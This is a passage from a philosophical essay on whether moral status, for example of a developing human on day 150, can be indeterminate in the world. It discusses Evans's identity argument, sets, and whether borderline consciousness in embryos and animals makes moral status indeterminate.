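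The candidate worlds of the embryo series give a more direct reason to think that indeterminate status is consistent with Evans's conclusion. These worlds do not differ in which humans there are or which of them is which, so every identity among the humans is determinate, but Cal's status is not. Harold Noonan, who has defended Evans's argument in several articles, describes a similar limit on what it shows about objects. He says that even if the proof succeeds, it shows only that every vague object is determinately distinct from every precise object and from every other vague object.

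Questions of identity might still arise from the nature of properties, from sets, or from the existence of the being whose status is in question.

### Is full moral status one of the precise properties?

Someone who thinks that full moral status begins somewhere around day 150 might say it is indeterminate whether full moral status is identical to the precise property of having reached day 150. Evans's argument applies to this claim, with properties in place of objects. Full moral status would be indeterminately identical to the property of having reached day 150, but that property is not indeterminately identical to itself, so they are different properties.

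The same reasoning applies to day 140, day 160 and every other exact line. People who believe in worldly indeterminacy and accept the proof should therefore say that full moral status is determinately distinct from all of these precise properties. They can consistently add that it is indeterminate whether Cal has full moral status, just as it can be indeterminate whether a stone is part of a mountain that is determinately distinct from every exactly bounded mass of rock.

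But each candidate world has a first day of full moral status. If that day is day 150, then in the embryo series exactly the humans who have reached day 150 have full status. On the version of the theory that keeps moral truths necessary, this match holds in every possibility within the package. The drawback is that it is then determinate that full moral status always goes together with one of the precise properties, and also determinate that it is not the same property as any of them.

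How much realists must give up depends on their kind of realism. Non-naturalists already hold that moral properties are distinct from natural ones, so the conclusion is not new to them. Naturalists must give up identifying full moral status with an exact biological property. They could instead identify it with a vague natural property, such as being well developed, because Evans's proof allows a vague property to be determinately identical to itself.

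One reply to Evans fits Schoenfield's argument rather well. Her argument from conceptual role semantics suggests that the world itself can leave a moral word without a settled reference. If so, "full moral status" may be such a phrase, and Williams thinks Evans's proof fails in cases of this kind. "Full moral status is the property of having reached day 150" is true at some candidate worlds and false at others, but no property is indeterminately identical to any other. It is unsettled which precise property makes it correct to refuse to kill, and that is not a question about identity.

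Priest notes that his model could treat properties in the same way as objects. This suggests a further option, on which there is a single vague property that we can make precise in several ways. But a realist who takes this option has to restrict Leibniz's law, which seems a lot to give up when the other replies are available.

### Sets with borderline members

The consequence just described is acceptable because two different properties can belong to exactly the same things. Sets, however, are identical if they have the same members, according to the axiom of extensionality. If full moral status were the set of beings that have it, indeterminate status would lead to a contradiction.

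Suppose a ward contains only Ada, Ben and Cal. Ada and Ben clearly have full moral status, and Cal is a borderline case. Let F be the set of those in the ward who have full status.

1. It is indeterminate whether Cal is a member of F, so it is indeterminate whether F is {Ada, Ben}, and also whether F is {Ada, Ben, Cal}.
2. By Evans's reasoning, F is distinct from both of these sets.
3. Since F is not {Ada, Ben}, it must have another member, who can only be Cal.
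4. Since F is not {Ada, Ben, Cal}, it must lack one of these members, who can only be Cal.
5. So Cal both is and is not a member of F.

This argument does not require S5 or a strengthened version of Leibniz's law. Saying that F is distinct from every precise set does not help, because F could only be a precise set.

Realists can deny that properties are sets, as non-naturalists already have reason to do, but this does not fully answer the argument. Even if full moral status is not a set, ordinary set theory implies that there is a set of those in the ward who have it, and the argument concerns that set.

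Williams's treatment of reference gives a better answer. "The set of those in the ward who have full status" refers to {Ada, Ben} at some candidate worlds and to {Ada, Ben, Cal} at others. Both sets are precise, and neither is indeterminately identical to anything. Line 2 therefore does not follow from line 1. This explanation looks right for a realist about worldly indeterminacy, because it requires only Cal's status to be unsettled.

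Someone could also give up extensionality. Yatabe and Inaoka, in *On Evans's Vague Object from Set Theoretic Viewpoint*, describe a consistent set theory in which two distinct sets can have exactly the same members. They count such sets as vague objects, and define indeterminate identity as having the same members without being the same set. Evans's five lines are then valid but do not lead to a contradiction. The theory does not help with Cal, because membership in it must always be determinate, so even its vague sets have sharp boundaries. It is also odd to call the identity of two sets indeterminate when they are distinct in the theory.

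Williams argues that the connection between indeterminate properties and indeterminate identity goes further than this example. He combines an argument from Barnes with one from Katherine Hawley. Applied to Cal, the reasoning is roughly this:

1. It is indeterminate whether Cal has full moral status.
2. So it is indeterminate whether there is such a thing as the state of affairs of Cal's having full moral status.
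3. Take the set of everything that is not itself a set, and the set of everything that is neither a set nor that state of affairs. They are different sets if and only if the state of affairs exists.
4. So it is indeterminate whether they are the same set.

If this argument works, ruling out *all* indeterminate identity statements whose indeterminacy comes from the world would also rule out indeterminate moral status. The argument depends on step 2, which requires facts to exist in addition to the beings and properties they involve. A moral realist can reject this view of facts without weakening their realism. Those who accept it can say that the description of at least one of the sets has no settled reference, as with F. The argument therefore makes Evans's proof matter more for moral status, but it doesn't supply the pair of precise names that the proof needs.

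### Whether there is anyone there

So far, Cal has been a definite being whose status is in doubt. But some philosophers think that a person is distinct from a human organism and comes into existence only when the organism has developed far enough. For them, it may be indeterminate on day 150 whether the incubator contains a person. The question is then whether there is a being, in addition to the organism, to have full status. Someone who thinks that the organism itself becomes a person does not face this question, since the organism clearly exists throughout.

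Barz offers a proof against indeterminate existence, modelled on Evans's. In words:

1. Suppose there is something such that it is indeterminate whether it is *a*.
2. But *a* is not such that it is indeterminate whether it is *a*.
3. If one thing has a property that another lacks, the two are determinately distinct.
4. So the thing in step 1 is determinately distinct from *a*, which contradicts step 1.

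Barz takes step 1 to express the claim that *a* exists indeterminately. That is doubtful, because two different claims are easy to confuse here:

- **∃x∇(x = a):** there is something such that it is indeterminate whether it is *a*.
- **∇∃x(x = a):** it is indeterminate whether there is anything that is *a*.

Barz refutes the first, given the strengthened version of Leibniz's law in step 3. But anyone who thinks it unsettled whether there is a person in the incubator has something more like the second in mind. They think that at some candidate worlds the incubator contains a person as well as an organism, and at others only an organism. This differs from thinking that it contains some definite thing whose identity with the person is in doubt. The proof does not apply to their claim, because they can put it without any name or identity sign, as "It is indeterminate whether there is a person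 in the incubator".

Sets again connect the question indirectly to identity. Williams discusses a dying cat on a mat, assuming that a cat's parts make up a further object only while they are caught up in a life. If it is unsettled whether the cat is still alive, it is unsettled whether "the set of everything on the mat" refers to a set that includes the cat or to one that contains only its parts. The same is true of the contents of the incubator if persons are further objects. In both cases, the description has no settled reference because the facts themselves are unsettled, so Evans's steps from statements to properties fail.

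The philosophers Howard Robinson and Dean Zimmerman draw the more radical conclusion that persons are immaterial, because every plausible physical candidate for being a person, such as a brain or a whole organism, has vague boundaries. Robinson argues that vague composite objects exist only as products of the way we conceptualize the world, and that whatever does the conceptualizing cannot itself be such a product, because that would lead to a regress. Zimmerman rejects this argument, objecting that heaps of sand are vague and could have existed even if there had been no minds to think of them.

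If persons are immaterial and their existence is never vague, there is a first moment at which the incubator contains one. Someone who thinks full moral status begins at that moment will expect a sharp boundary somewhere in the embryo series, although no microscope could find it. But Evans's proof shows at most that a person is never indeterminately identical to a brain or an organism. A person could still be a vague material thing, determinately distinct from every precise one, so the proof does not establish that persons are immaterial or that such a boundary exists.

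## Whether indeterminate consciousness makes moral status indeterminate

Many people think the moral status of the human in the incubator depends on whether it has begun to feel anything. A strict version of this view is sentientism, which van der Deijl (2025) defines in *Sentientism and the Welfare Level View* as the view that all and only sentient individuals have moral status. A being is sentient if it can have conscious experiences, and an experience is conscious if there is "something it's like" to have it, in Thomas Nagel's phrase. Van der Deijl challenges two versions of sentientism, but according to Dung's *Preserving the Normative Significance of Sentience*, almost all ethicists accept the weaker claim that consciousness is one source of moral status.

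Suppose that the human is clearly not conscious before day 140, is clearly conscious from day 160, and is a borderline case on day 150. A sentientist can then reason as follows:

1. It is determinate that the human has moral status if and only if the human is conscious.
2. It is indeterminate whether the human at day 150 is conscious.
3. So it is indeterminate whether the human at day 150 has moral status.

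The conclusion is about having any moral status, but the same argument applies to full moral status if consciousness is what gives a human full status. The argument is valid, but someone who thinks that a human's potential also confers moral status can reject premise 1. Premise 2 is controversial because many philosophers think that consciousness, unlike baldness, cannot have borderline cases.

### Four options

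Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, argues that there must be borderline cases somewhere. Whatever we think about frogs, snails and jellyfish, our answers must fit one of four patterns:

- Nothing is conscious.
- Everything is conscious, including electrons.
- A sharp line separates conscious beings from the rest.
- Some beings are borderline cases.

Panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious, and eliminativism, the view that nothing is, are hard to believe, and they may not avoid the choice between a sharp boundary and a vague one. Panpsychists still have to say which combinations of particles form a further conscious system. Unless they count every scattered collection, they need a boundary, sharp or vague. Eliminativists usually reject only a philosophically loaded notion of consciousness. They still need a term for what distinguishes a waking person from a stone,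 and that term will have a sharp or vague boundary.

Schwitzgebel's case against a sharp line starts from the leading scientific theories of consciousness. According to global workspace theory, a mental state is conscious if its information is widely available in the brain, for example to memory, speech and planning. On other theories, consciousness depends on flexible learning or on the brain's representation of its own states. Availability, flexible learning and self-representation all come in degrees, and none of the theories gives a reason to expect a precise threshold for consciousness.

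Schwitzgebel finds no evidence that many properties change together at every transition into consciousness, as they do when water freezes. This weakens the reply that consciousness arrives suddenly. People falling asleep or coming out of anaesthesia often pass through intermediate states, and no moment in fetal development stands out as the one when experience begins. If consciousness nonetheless begins in an instant while memory, attention and behaviour hardly change, it makes almost no difference to what a being does. Even freezing takes a little time, and a perfectly sudden beginning would be more abrupt than the biological processes that produce it.

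Alternatively, consciousness might begin with a tiny amount, which Schwitzgebel compares to a single luminous penny. Having one penny is very much like having none, but the difference is still sharp. *The Gradability of ‘Conscious’* (2026) argues that "conscious" sometimes works as a "minimal-standard" adjective, like "wet". A towel with any moisture on it is wet, although some towels are wetter than others. If "conscious" works like this, degrees of consciousness do not by themselves produce borderline cases.

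Schwitzgebel objects that it is hard to find a creature with only the smallest possible amount of consciousness. A lizard has complex vision, so if it has any conscious visual experience, it presumably experiences more than a grey dot. The same seems true of ants and snails, and continuing to look for simpler creatures leads close to panpsychism. This objection seems weaker for the embryo series, because a human's senses develop from almost nothing. But the human's nervous system may already be very complicated when the first experience occurs, and it would be surprising if it then produced only the smallest possible amount of consciousness.

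Borderline consciousness therefore looks like the most natural option for someone who thinks consciousness depends on ordinary biological processes. But it does not follow that the world itself is unsettled. Schwitzgebel's main claim is that "conscious" is vague like "green", rather than precise like a phrase for an electron's lowest energy level. Epistemicists can accept this and explain the vagueness of "conscious" the same way they explain the vagueness of "green".

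### Whether anyone can conceive of a borderline experience

We can easily picture a colour between green and blue, but not a state between having an experience and having none. People who try usually imagine a faint or confused experience, which is still an experience. Michael Antony, Jonathan Simon and Michael Tye have each based an argument on this difficulty.

In *Are our concepts conscious state and conscious creature vague?* (2008), Antony sets out four conditions for conceiving of borderline cases and argues that "conscious state" fails some of them. As Schwitzgebel explains the argument, anyone who understands "bald" can imagine a series of men with less and less hair, but consciousness has nothing comparable to hair. A series of ever simpler experiences consists entirely of conscious states. A series of ever simpler brains does not help either, because our concept of consciousness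 is neutral about whether consciousness is physical.

Simon, in *Vagueness and Zombies* (2017), relies on the idea that zombies are conceivable. A zombie is a creature physically just like one of us but without any experience. In outline, the argument runs:

1. For every borderline case of a word, there is some description that shows a sufficiently competent speaker *what makes it* a borderline case.
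2. Since zombies are conceivable, no physical description of a creature lets anyone rule out, by reasoning alone, that the creature determinately lacks experience.
3. So no physical description shows what makes a creature a borderline case of "conscious".
4. No description that mentions experience shows this either.
5. So "conscious" has no borderline cases.

For example, "five foot ten" is the required kind of description for "tall" when the comparison is with ordinary European men. Simon thinks that whether fish and fetuses can have borderline moral status probably depends on whether they can be borderline conscious.

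Schwitzgebel replies that the demand to imagine a borderline experience is incoherent. Asking what such a state is like assumes that it is determinately like something, in which case it wouldn't be borderline. This is like looking only at clearly bald people and concluding that nobody is borderline bald. Borderline consciousness is conceivable in the less demanding sense that its description contains no contradiction. Our failure to imagine it doesn't show that it is impossible, just as a schoolchild's failure to picture 3*i* sheep doesn't show a mistake in the mathematics of imaginary numbers.

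Antony and Simon could answer that a competent speaker should at least be able to recognize a borderline case from a description. Schwitzgebel responds that we may not yet fully understand our own concept. In 1500, people could talk about gold and living things without knowing where the boundaries of those categories lay. Antony, too, allows that scientific progress might replace our sharp concept of consciousness with a graded one.

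Geoffrey Hall's *Is Consciousness Vague?* (2022) answers Antony and Simon differently. According to David Papineau, who reviewed Tye's book on the subject for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Hall explores how vagueness in consciousness could prevent definite knowledge of borderline cases. To illustrate, suppose it is indeterminate whether someone falling asleep is having an experience. It may then also be indeterminate whether there is anything for her to notice. If so, she never definitely knows by introspection that she is in a borderline state, even if people enter such states every night. Papineau makes the related point that if we imagine an experience by putting ourselves into a similar state, an attempt to imagine a borderline experience would succeed only in a borderline way.

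These replies explain why we would find borderline experiences hard to imagine even if they existed, so our difficulty in imagining them is poor evidence that they do not exist. Simon's argument is harder to dismiss because it also concerns descriptions from the outside. But Simon distinguishes borderline cases from indeterminate ones. A word could be indeterminate in ways that no competent speaker would notice, and Simon would not call it vague on that basis alone. The argument therefore does not rule out indeterminacy that comes from the world rather than from the rules for using "conscious".

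On Barnes and Williams's theory of such indeterminacy, the human at day 150 either has an experience or has none, and it is unsettled which. There is therefore no third condition to imagine. Someone who can imagine both possibilities has imagined everything the theory requires, though they may still find it puzzling that nothing settles which is actual.

Schwitzgebel recalls in a blog post, *Michael Tye on Vagueness about Consciousness* (2021), that Tye once defended the view that consciousness is vague. Tye's book *Vagueness and the Evolution of Consciousness* describes a paradox. Consciousness must be vague if it depends on brain processes, but it seems that it cannot be vague. Tye's solution is that the basic particles of physics already have a simple, sharp property called consciousness\*. When particles make up a mental state that represents something and is ready to guide action, consciousness\*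 passes to that state.

Papineau objects that it can be vague whether particles are arranged in the right way. A sharp line between the arrangements that receive consciousness\* and those that don't would be as arbitrary as the lines Tye criticizes in other theories. Papineau would rather accept that consciousness is vague. In the nineteenth century, many people would have denied that anything could be borderline alive, because they thought life required a vital force. Our conviction that consciousness is sharp might similarly come from thinking of it as something non-physical.

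### Animals and the reference of "conscious"

Birch (2022), in *Materialism and the Moral Status of Animals*, regards the vagueness discussed so far as mild. Evolution is gradual, so there were probably borderline cases of having a neocortex, for example, but all living mammals clearly have one. If few living species are borderline conscious, people will rarely have to decide how to treat a borderline case. This is less reassuring about the embryo series, because if human development includes a borderline stage, everyone who is born has gone through it.

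Birch is more worried about a radical indeterminacy that would affect most of the animal kingdom. Birch argues that it follows from type-B materialism, a popular theory which says that consciousness is a physical property, but that nobody could discover this just by reasoning from the physical facts. Type-B materialists usually explain this by saying that we think about our experiences with special concepts, unlike those of physics.

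People's beliefs about a thing normally help determine what their word for it refers to. Type-B materialists can make little use of this, because they reject many common beliefs about consciousness, such as that it is irreducible and that introspection fully reveals its nature. People also can't defer to experts about the word "conscious", as they do with "arthritis", because textbooks explain it by appeal to the reader's own experience. The remaining option is that "conscious" refers to the physical property shared by the states to which we apply it in ourselves.

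But these states share more than one physical property. Following Papineau's earlier work, Birch concentrates on two:

- **F**, a functional property, such as making information available throughout the brain;
- **N**, the mechanism of nerve cells that produces F in humans.

F and N always occur together in humans, so our use of "conscious" in our own case fits both equally well. Other mammals may also have N. Consciousness in humans seems closely tied to the neocortex, so birds, fish and octopuses probably lack N, but many of them may have F. Birch mentions that future robots and AI systems might also have F without N. If nothing settles whether "conscious" refers to F or to N, it is indeterminate whether beings with F but not N are conscious. Papineau compares this to a community that has a word for whale oil and starts importing a petroleum product with the same look and uses. There may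 be no fact about whether the old word applies to the new product.

Nicholas Shea suggests that a concept refers to whichever property explains why the predictions we make with it succeed. For example, people can usually predict that they will remember what they consciously saw better than what they saw unconsciously. Birch replies that F explains this success in terms of mental functions and N explains it in terms of nerve cells, and that neither explanation is better.

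The Fading Qualia Argument might seem to favour F. If chips with the same function replaced someone's nerve cells one by one, their experience would seem to remain even after N had gone, since it is hard to believe that it would slowly fade without their noticing or vanish when a single cell was replaced. Mogensen (2025), in *How to resist the Fading Qualia Argument*, replies that we can resist this reasoning if consciousness has vague boundaries and the brain activity behind it has a certain holistic structure. Mild vagueness may thus help to preserve the radical indeterminacy. By contrast, Antony (2006), in *Papineau on the vagueness of phenomenal concepts*, finds several problems with the argument on which Birch builds and concludes that it fails.

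Birch connects this with ethics using a principle weaker than sentientism. If a being's interests register in its conscious experience, they deserve higher priority than those of a non-conscious being that behaves similarly. Together with the claim about F and N, this principle is supposed to make it indeterminate whether a crow's interests deserve the higher priority.

The indeterminacy that Birch describes lies in our concept of consciousness. An all-knowing speaker with separate words for F and N could report that the crow has F and lacks N, and this would leave nothing about the crow's mind unsettled. By Barnes's test, this is not worldly indeterminacy. Schwitzgebel defends a different kind of indeterminacy. He hopes that "conscious" picks out a single property, or close to it, and argues only that this property has a vague boundary.

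### Ways of treating the crow

Even if there is no fact about what we owe crows, we still have to decide how to treat them. Birch considers four principles for dealing with an animal that is neither determinately conscious nor determinately non-conscious. Three of them apply whenever the animal might suffer.

| Principle | Birch's worry |
|---|---|
| Treat the animal as conscious or as non-conscious, but stay consistent with that choice later. | One arbitrary choice governs a person's dealings with most of the animal kingdom. |
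| Treat it in every way as if it were conscious. | If only one of two beings can be saved from torture, it makes no difference that only one is determinately conscious. |
| Treat it as conscious, but always put determinately conscious animals first. | Animals come first simply because they have nerve mechanisms like ours. |
| Treat it as conscious, but give determinately conscious animals more weight. | The same favouritism remains, and any figure for the extra weight seems arbitrary. |

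Birch illustrates the favouritism by imagining a bird that evolves a human-like capacity for ethics and introspection. The bird's concept of consciousness is undecided between F and N\*, the mechanism that produces F in birds. Humans have F but not N\*. Under the first principle, the bird may treat humans as if they were not conscious, and under the last two it must give them lower priority than other birds. If we would object to this, we should hesitate to treat the bird the same way.

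The objection is powerful because the bird has made no mistake about biology or its own concept. It has let the concept's origin decide whose suffering counts most, which does not seem like a moral reason. Birch does not conclude that type-B materialism is false, since rejecting a theory only because its consequences are bleak would be wishful thinking.

### The argument against sentientism

Kammerer, in *Ethics without sentience* (2022), draws a more radical conclusion, that if the mind is material then consciousness probably has no special moral significance. Dung sets out one of Kammerer's arguments as follows:

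1. For a wide range of beings, it is metaphysically indeterminate whether they are sentient.
2. If sentientism is true, it is then metaphysically indeterminate whether these beings have moral status.
3. But it is not metaphysically indeterminate, for a wide range of beings, whether they have moral status.
4. So sentientism is false.

Kammerer supports step 1 by combining Birch's point about F and N with an observation by Peter Carruthers. Animal brains share information internally in ways that resemble the human way to varying degrees and in different respects. Nothing about our concept of consciousness seems to determine how similar to a human brain a rabbit's brain must be for the rabbit to count as conscious.

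Step 2 holds if sentience is the only source of moral status. A sentientist who accepts other sources can deny this step, but then consciousness may have little influence on the status of the animals people disagree about. The main reason for step 3 is that our obligations often depend on who has moral status. If there were no fact about this, people would have to settle it by convention, and their obligations would be arbitrary.

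Dung answers that sentientists need to accept only moderate indeterminacy. The argument about F and N depends on type-B materialism, and sentientists can adopt type-A physicalism instead. Type-A physicalists think our ordinary concept of consciousness is already a concept of something physical or functional. This concept may involve certain beliefs, for example that someone who reports seeing an object is usually conscious of it, or that a machine that merely looks up its responses in a table is not conscious. These beliefs can help fix what "conscious" refers to, much as the belief that water is a clear liquid helps fix what "water" refers to.

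Some borderline cases would remain, but Dung thinks ethics has to allow for them anyway, since sorites arguments apply to moral obligations in general. Rival accounts of moral status have borderline cases too. If status depends on preferences or rationality instead, physicalists should expect those to develop as gradually as consciousness does.

This second point is convincing, so day 150 should not trouble a sentientist. The reply to the argument about F and N is weaker. Dung admits that it fails if type-B materialism is more plausible than type-A physicalism, and argues that we should give up type-B materialism because sentientism and the view that moral status is mostly determinate are better supported. It is strange to use ethical convictions to decide how a concept gets its reference, though the argument is more than wishful thinking. Kammerer replies that the special significance of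 consciousness is "still very much under threat".

A further problem for the argument is that "metaphysically indeterminate" could describe either language or the world. The reasons for step 1 concern what a concept refers to, so they support semantic indeterminacy. If the steps concern semantic indeterminacy, step 2 does not follow, because moral status could depend on F whether or not "conscious" refers to it. If they concern indeterminacy in the world, step 2 is plausible, but the reasons given for step 1 no longer support it. The worry about convention also applies only to the semantic reading, since no convention could settle something that is indeterminate in the world.

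### Which combinations place the indeterminacy in the world

The source of indeterminate moral status therefore depends on the link between consciousness and status as well as on consciousness itself. The main combinations are these:

| What is unsettled about consciousness | What gives a being moral status | Where the indeterminacy of status lies |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the being is conscious, because of the world | Consciousness | In the world |
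| Which precise property "conscious" refers to | Whatever "conscious" refers to | In language |
| Which precise property "conscious" refers to | One particular property, such as F | Nowhere |
| Which precise property "conscious" refers to | It is unsettled which property does | In the world, because of morality |
| Nothing, because there is a sharp boundary | Consciousness | Nowhere, though we may not know the boundary |

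The first combination is the only one in which moral status inherits worldly indeterminacy from consciousness, and it is hard for materialists to accept. If consciousness is just a sufficiently large workspace in the brain, an all-knowing speaker can state the workspace's exact size without using the word "conscious", just as they can state how many hairs someone has without using the word "bald". The vagueness that Schwitzgebel infers from gradual biological processes would then normally be semantic.

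Dualists, who think consciousness is a fundamental addition to the physical world, cannot leave it out. They also have a simple way to reconcile indeterminate status with necessary moral truths. Many think two possible worlds can be physically identical but differ in who is conscious. The candidate worlds for day 150 could then all be possible and share the same moral principles, because they would differ in a non-moral respect.

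But dualists have trouble allowing for vague consciousness. Goff (2014) argues in *Orthodox property dualism+the linguistic theory of vagueness=panpsychism* that standard property dualists who think all vagueness is linguistic must deny that it is ever vague whether something is conscious. A dualist could avoid this conclusion by accepting vagueness in the world. Perkins argues in a dissertation on vagueness and the mind that strong versions of dualism cannot allow borderline consciousness at all.

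Birch's crow illustrates the second combination if moral priority goes with whatever our concept of consciousness refers to. A robust realist has good reason to reject that assumption, and it is the same reason Schoenfield gave for rejecting the anthropologist's help. People would not discover whether a crow's suffering deserves priority by making their concept of consciousness more precise. This holds even if "conscious" is a stable term, as Sud suggests, because what a concept refers to should not decide who matters.

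The realist is then left with the third or fourth combination. F may be what matters morally, in which case the crow's interests have a determinate claim to priority even though it is indeterminate whether the crow is conscious. Or morality itself may not settle whether F or N matters. The same choice arises in the embryo series if it is indeterminate whether "conscious" refers to a property that begins on day 140 or one that begins on day 160. Vagueness in the word would make the human's moral status on day 150 indeterminate only if morality did not settle which property matters.

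Gough (2025), in *Phenomenal consciousness and moral status*, proposes that moral status partly determines which beings are conscious, rather than the other way round. Moral facts might then settle whether "conscious" applies to the crow when the facts about its brain do not. But if the crow's moral status were itself indeterminate, that could make it indeterminate whether the crow is conscious.

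## Whether better concepts could remove the indeterminacy

If the indeterminacy at day 150 comes from our concepts, better concepts might remove it. Schoenfield's argument implies that they could not, at least if robust realism is true. But she mainly discusses which acts are permissible, so her conclusion may not cover moral status.

### From permissible acts to moral status

We could extend the argument by assuming, as before, that killing the human in the incubator to save several others is wrong exactly when the human has full status. But this works only if the link between wrongness and full status is determinate, and there are two ways it might not be.

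Permissibility might be settled even when moral status is indeterminate. Williams (2017) notes in *Indeterminate Oughts* that a moral code could contain special rules for borderline cases. For example, the duty to keep promises might lapse whenever it is borderline whether anyone promised. Morality might likewise forbid killing any borderline case of a person. Killing the human on day 150 would then be determinately wrong, even though the human's status remained indeterminate. Williams doubts that such rules could remove all indeterminacy about what people ought to do, because sorites series for "permissible" are so easy to construct.

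Permissibility might also be indeterminate when moral status is settled. Someone with a bag of goods to give away may know exactly how much good it would do at an arts charity and at a homeless charity, yet there may be no fact about how much art is worth as much as one less night on the street. Amputations seems to be such a case, because nobody doubts the moral status of the person who would lose an arm. In Cheryl's case too, the moral weight of the holiday might be unsettled even if the fetus's status is settled.

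The alternative is to apply Schoenfield's reasoning directly to moral status. "Full moral status" seems to belong with "person" and "conscious", which Sud regards as both stable and vague. A community might refuse, as we do, to kill any being with full moral status even to save several others, but confidently attribute that status from day 145. We would seem to disagree with this community about when humans come to matter, and not just to use a phrase differently.

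But stability is not enough, because Barnes's test applies only to how things fundamentally are, and moral status may depend on something more basic. Sud mentions a broader definition, on which vagueness is in the world if it remains in any language whose words all have determinate reference, whether or not the language describes anything fundamental. Even baldness could then be vague in the world, if "bald" determinately referred to a single property and it was indeterminate whether some man had it.

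Under the broader definition, a realist no longer has to show that moral status is fundamental. But she still has to show that "full moral status" refers to one property with borderline cases, rather than it being indeterminate which of several precise properties it refers to. She also has to explain where the indeterminacy comes from. If she thinks status is derivative, she must find something unsettled in the more basic facts or in how status depends on them, because if both were settled, status would be too.

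### Stipulating a boundary

The simplest refinement would be for everyone to agree that full moral status begins on day 150. Setting a boundary by agreement works for some words. Apple growers could define "red" by reflectance, and nobody would object that they had missed the truth about whether Kidd's apple is red.

In *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status*, Floris and Timmer compare moral status with other cases in which a small change in degree crosses a sharp line. Laws of nature explain why water freezes at a certain temperature and an aircraft breaks the sound barrier at a certain speed. Exam rules explain why one more mark turns a fail into a pass. Neither kind of explanation seems available for moral status.

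If "full moral status" is shifty, the agreement would change what the phrase refers to, and "The human at day 150 has full moral status" would become true. But anyone who thinks that the anthropologist's data about usage should not end Cheryl's agonizing will think the same of a vote about usage. If the phrase is stable, even unanimous agreement would not change its reference. To refer to something else, people would have to introduce a new phrase that merely sounded like the old one.

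Suppose the new concept has its own name, "status-150". The human at day 150 clearly has status-150, but someone deciding whether to end the human's life still has to ask whether that is a good enough reason to refuse. If the agreement includes a policy of never killing beings with status-150, people can ask whether the policy is right. Without a policy, the new word does not help anyone decide what to do.

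A defender of the semantic account could answer that the question remains only because "right" and "ought" are also vague, and that we should make them precise too. We would then be in the same position as Regina, who still had to choose when two precise versions of "ought" conflicted. Stipulating precise meanings is therefore enough to classify stages of development, but someone who has to decide how to act would only be replacing the question with a different one.

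### Many precise kinds of status

We could have a word for each possible boundary instead of choosing one. "Status-140" would name a property that humans acquire on day 140, "status-141" one that they acquire on day 141, and so on up to "status-160". We could then describe the human at day 150 exactly, as having the first eleven properties and lacking the other ten.

The semantic account already commits a realist to properties like these, whether they are all fundamental or all depend on a few fundamental ones. Sud admits that neither version may seem attractive.

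The drawback of making them all fundamental is clearest in Lewis's terms, in which the most basic properties are "perfectly natural". Sud (2018), in *Vague Naturalness as Ersatz Metaphysical Vagueness*, explains why a theory should have as few of these properties, and as few unexplained necessary connections between them, as possible. Someone who thinks full moral status is perfectly natural already accepts one such connection, since a human's non-moral features necessarily fix its moral status. They accept it because they think moral facts cannot be explained in any other way.

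With 21 fundamental kinds of status, there are 21 connections of this sort. The kinds are also connected to each other, because no human in the series could have status-150 without status-149. Using milliseconds instead of days would raise the number of properties to more than a billion. The additional properties seem to explain nothing that a single one would not.

The other version has fewer fundamental properties, but we have to take the underlying moral theory on trust, because nobody has discovered it yet. Williams calls the language of such a theory "moralese", and finds a perfectly precise moralese hard to imagine. His best candidate, like one of Schoenfield's exceptions, is a theory that considers only pleasure, but he sees no reason to believe that amounts of pleasure are always determinate.

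### Whether "perfectly natural" is vague

A realist might prefer to say that just one of the precise kinds of status is fundamental. But many philosophers think that a fundamental property with borderline cases requires vagueness in the world. Sud finds the same pattern of argument in debates about ethics, personal identity, consciousness and even uranium. Applied to moral status, the argument is that these claims are inconsistent:

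1. It is indeterminate whether some being has full moral status.
2. Full moral status is perfectly natural.
3. There is no vagueness in the world.

Claims 1 and 3 imply that it is undecided which of several precise properties "full moral status" refers to. Suppose that exactly one of these is perfectly natural, which avoids the excess just described. By claim 2, "full moral status" refers to a perfectly natural property, so it seems to refer determinately to that one, in which case its reference is not undecided. Someone who is sure of claims 1 and 2 must then give up claim 3. This is a shorter argument for something like Schoenfield's conclusion.

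Sud shows a gap in the reasoning. Exactly one of the many overlapping masses of rock around Kilimanjaro is a mountain, and "Kilimanjaro" refers to a mountain. The name is still vague, because it is vague *which* mass of rock is a mountain. It could likewise be vague which kind of status is perfectly natural. To rule this out, the argument needs the premise that "perfectly natural" cannot be vague unless the world is.

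Sud rejects this premise. Lewis introduced "perfectly natural" as part of a theory in which natural properties, among other things, make the things that share them resemble one another. If "resemble" is vague, "perfectly natural" may be vague too. Suppose that personhood is perfectly natural, that Mary is clearly a person, and that a series of a hundred beings runs from Bob1, who is clearly a person, to Bob100, who clearly is not. Mary resembles Bob1 in being a person. She does not resemble Bob100, because they share no other natural property. For some Bobs in the middle, it is vague whether Mary resembles them in being a person.

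The meanings of other theoretical terms have also turned out to be unsettled. Newton's word "mass" fits two different properties in relativity theory, rest mass and inertial mass, about equally well. It is natural to say that the word's meaning did not settle which one it referred to, and this does not imply that anything in the physical world was vague.

Someone who believes in reference magnets might object that the phrase "full moral status" would refer to the uniquely natural property and so be precise. Sud answers that if it is vague which candidate best combines naturalness and fit with usage, it is also vague what the phrase refers to. The objection needs the stronger principle that a word *determinately* refers to the best candidate, and that principle cannot be true if it is ever vague which candidate is best.

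Another objection is that, as Barnes holds, indeterminacy about what is fundamental is already indeterminacy in the world. Sud does not accept that indeterminacy is itself a basic feature of reality. He distinguishes this from the claim that it is indeterminate which things are fundamental, which may only mean that nobody has given "fundamental" a precise enough meaning.

Sud therefore seems to have shown that the three claims are consistent, but a robust realist may not like the result. If the vagueness of "perfectly natural" is only semantic, we could replace it with two more precise terms, one that applies to status-140 and one that applies to status-160, and nothing in the world would make one better than the other. The realist's belief that reality itself makes one kind of status special would then be true only in a sense that depends on imprecise words such as "resemble". It is hard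 to believe that metaphysicians would bring Cheryl closer to solving her problem by making those words more precise.

### Replacing the threshold with degrees

A third way to refine the concept is to stop asking when full status begins. Schoenfield made an exception for theories with no on/off notions. On such a theory, the claims of the human in the incubator might grow stronger from day to day.

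Floris and Timmer move partly in this direction because they think thresholds are arbitrary. They call a threshold arbitrary if nothing justifies placing it at one degree rather than another. Allen Buchanan, Ian Carter and Thomas Christiano have replied that the threshold for moral status is merely vague, and that vagueness is acceptable. Floris and Timmer object that whether vagueness is acceptable depends on what is at stake. "You can play outside until it gets dark" is a good rule for children, but a vague line seems a poor basis for deciding how much a being matters.

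This objection is strongest against a line that somebody has chosen. If the world itself leaves unsettled where full status begins, nobody drew the line or has to justify drawing it, though an explanation would still be welcome. Floris and Timmer describe the vagueness as metaphysical because it would remain even if we knew everything about the beings concerned. That rules out ignorance about those beings as its source, but the vagueness could still come from unsettled usage.

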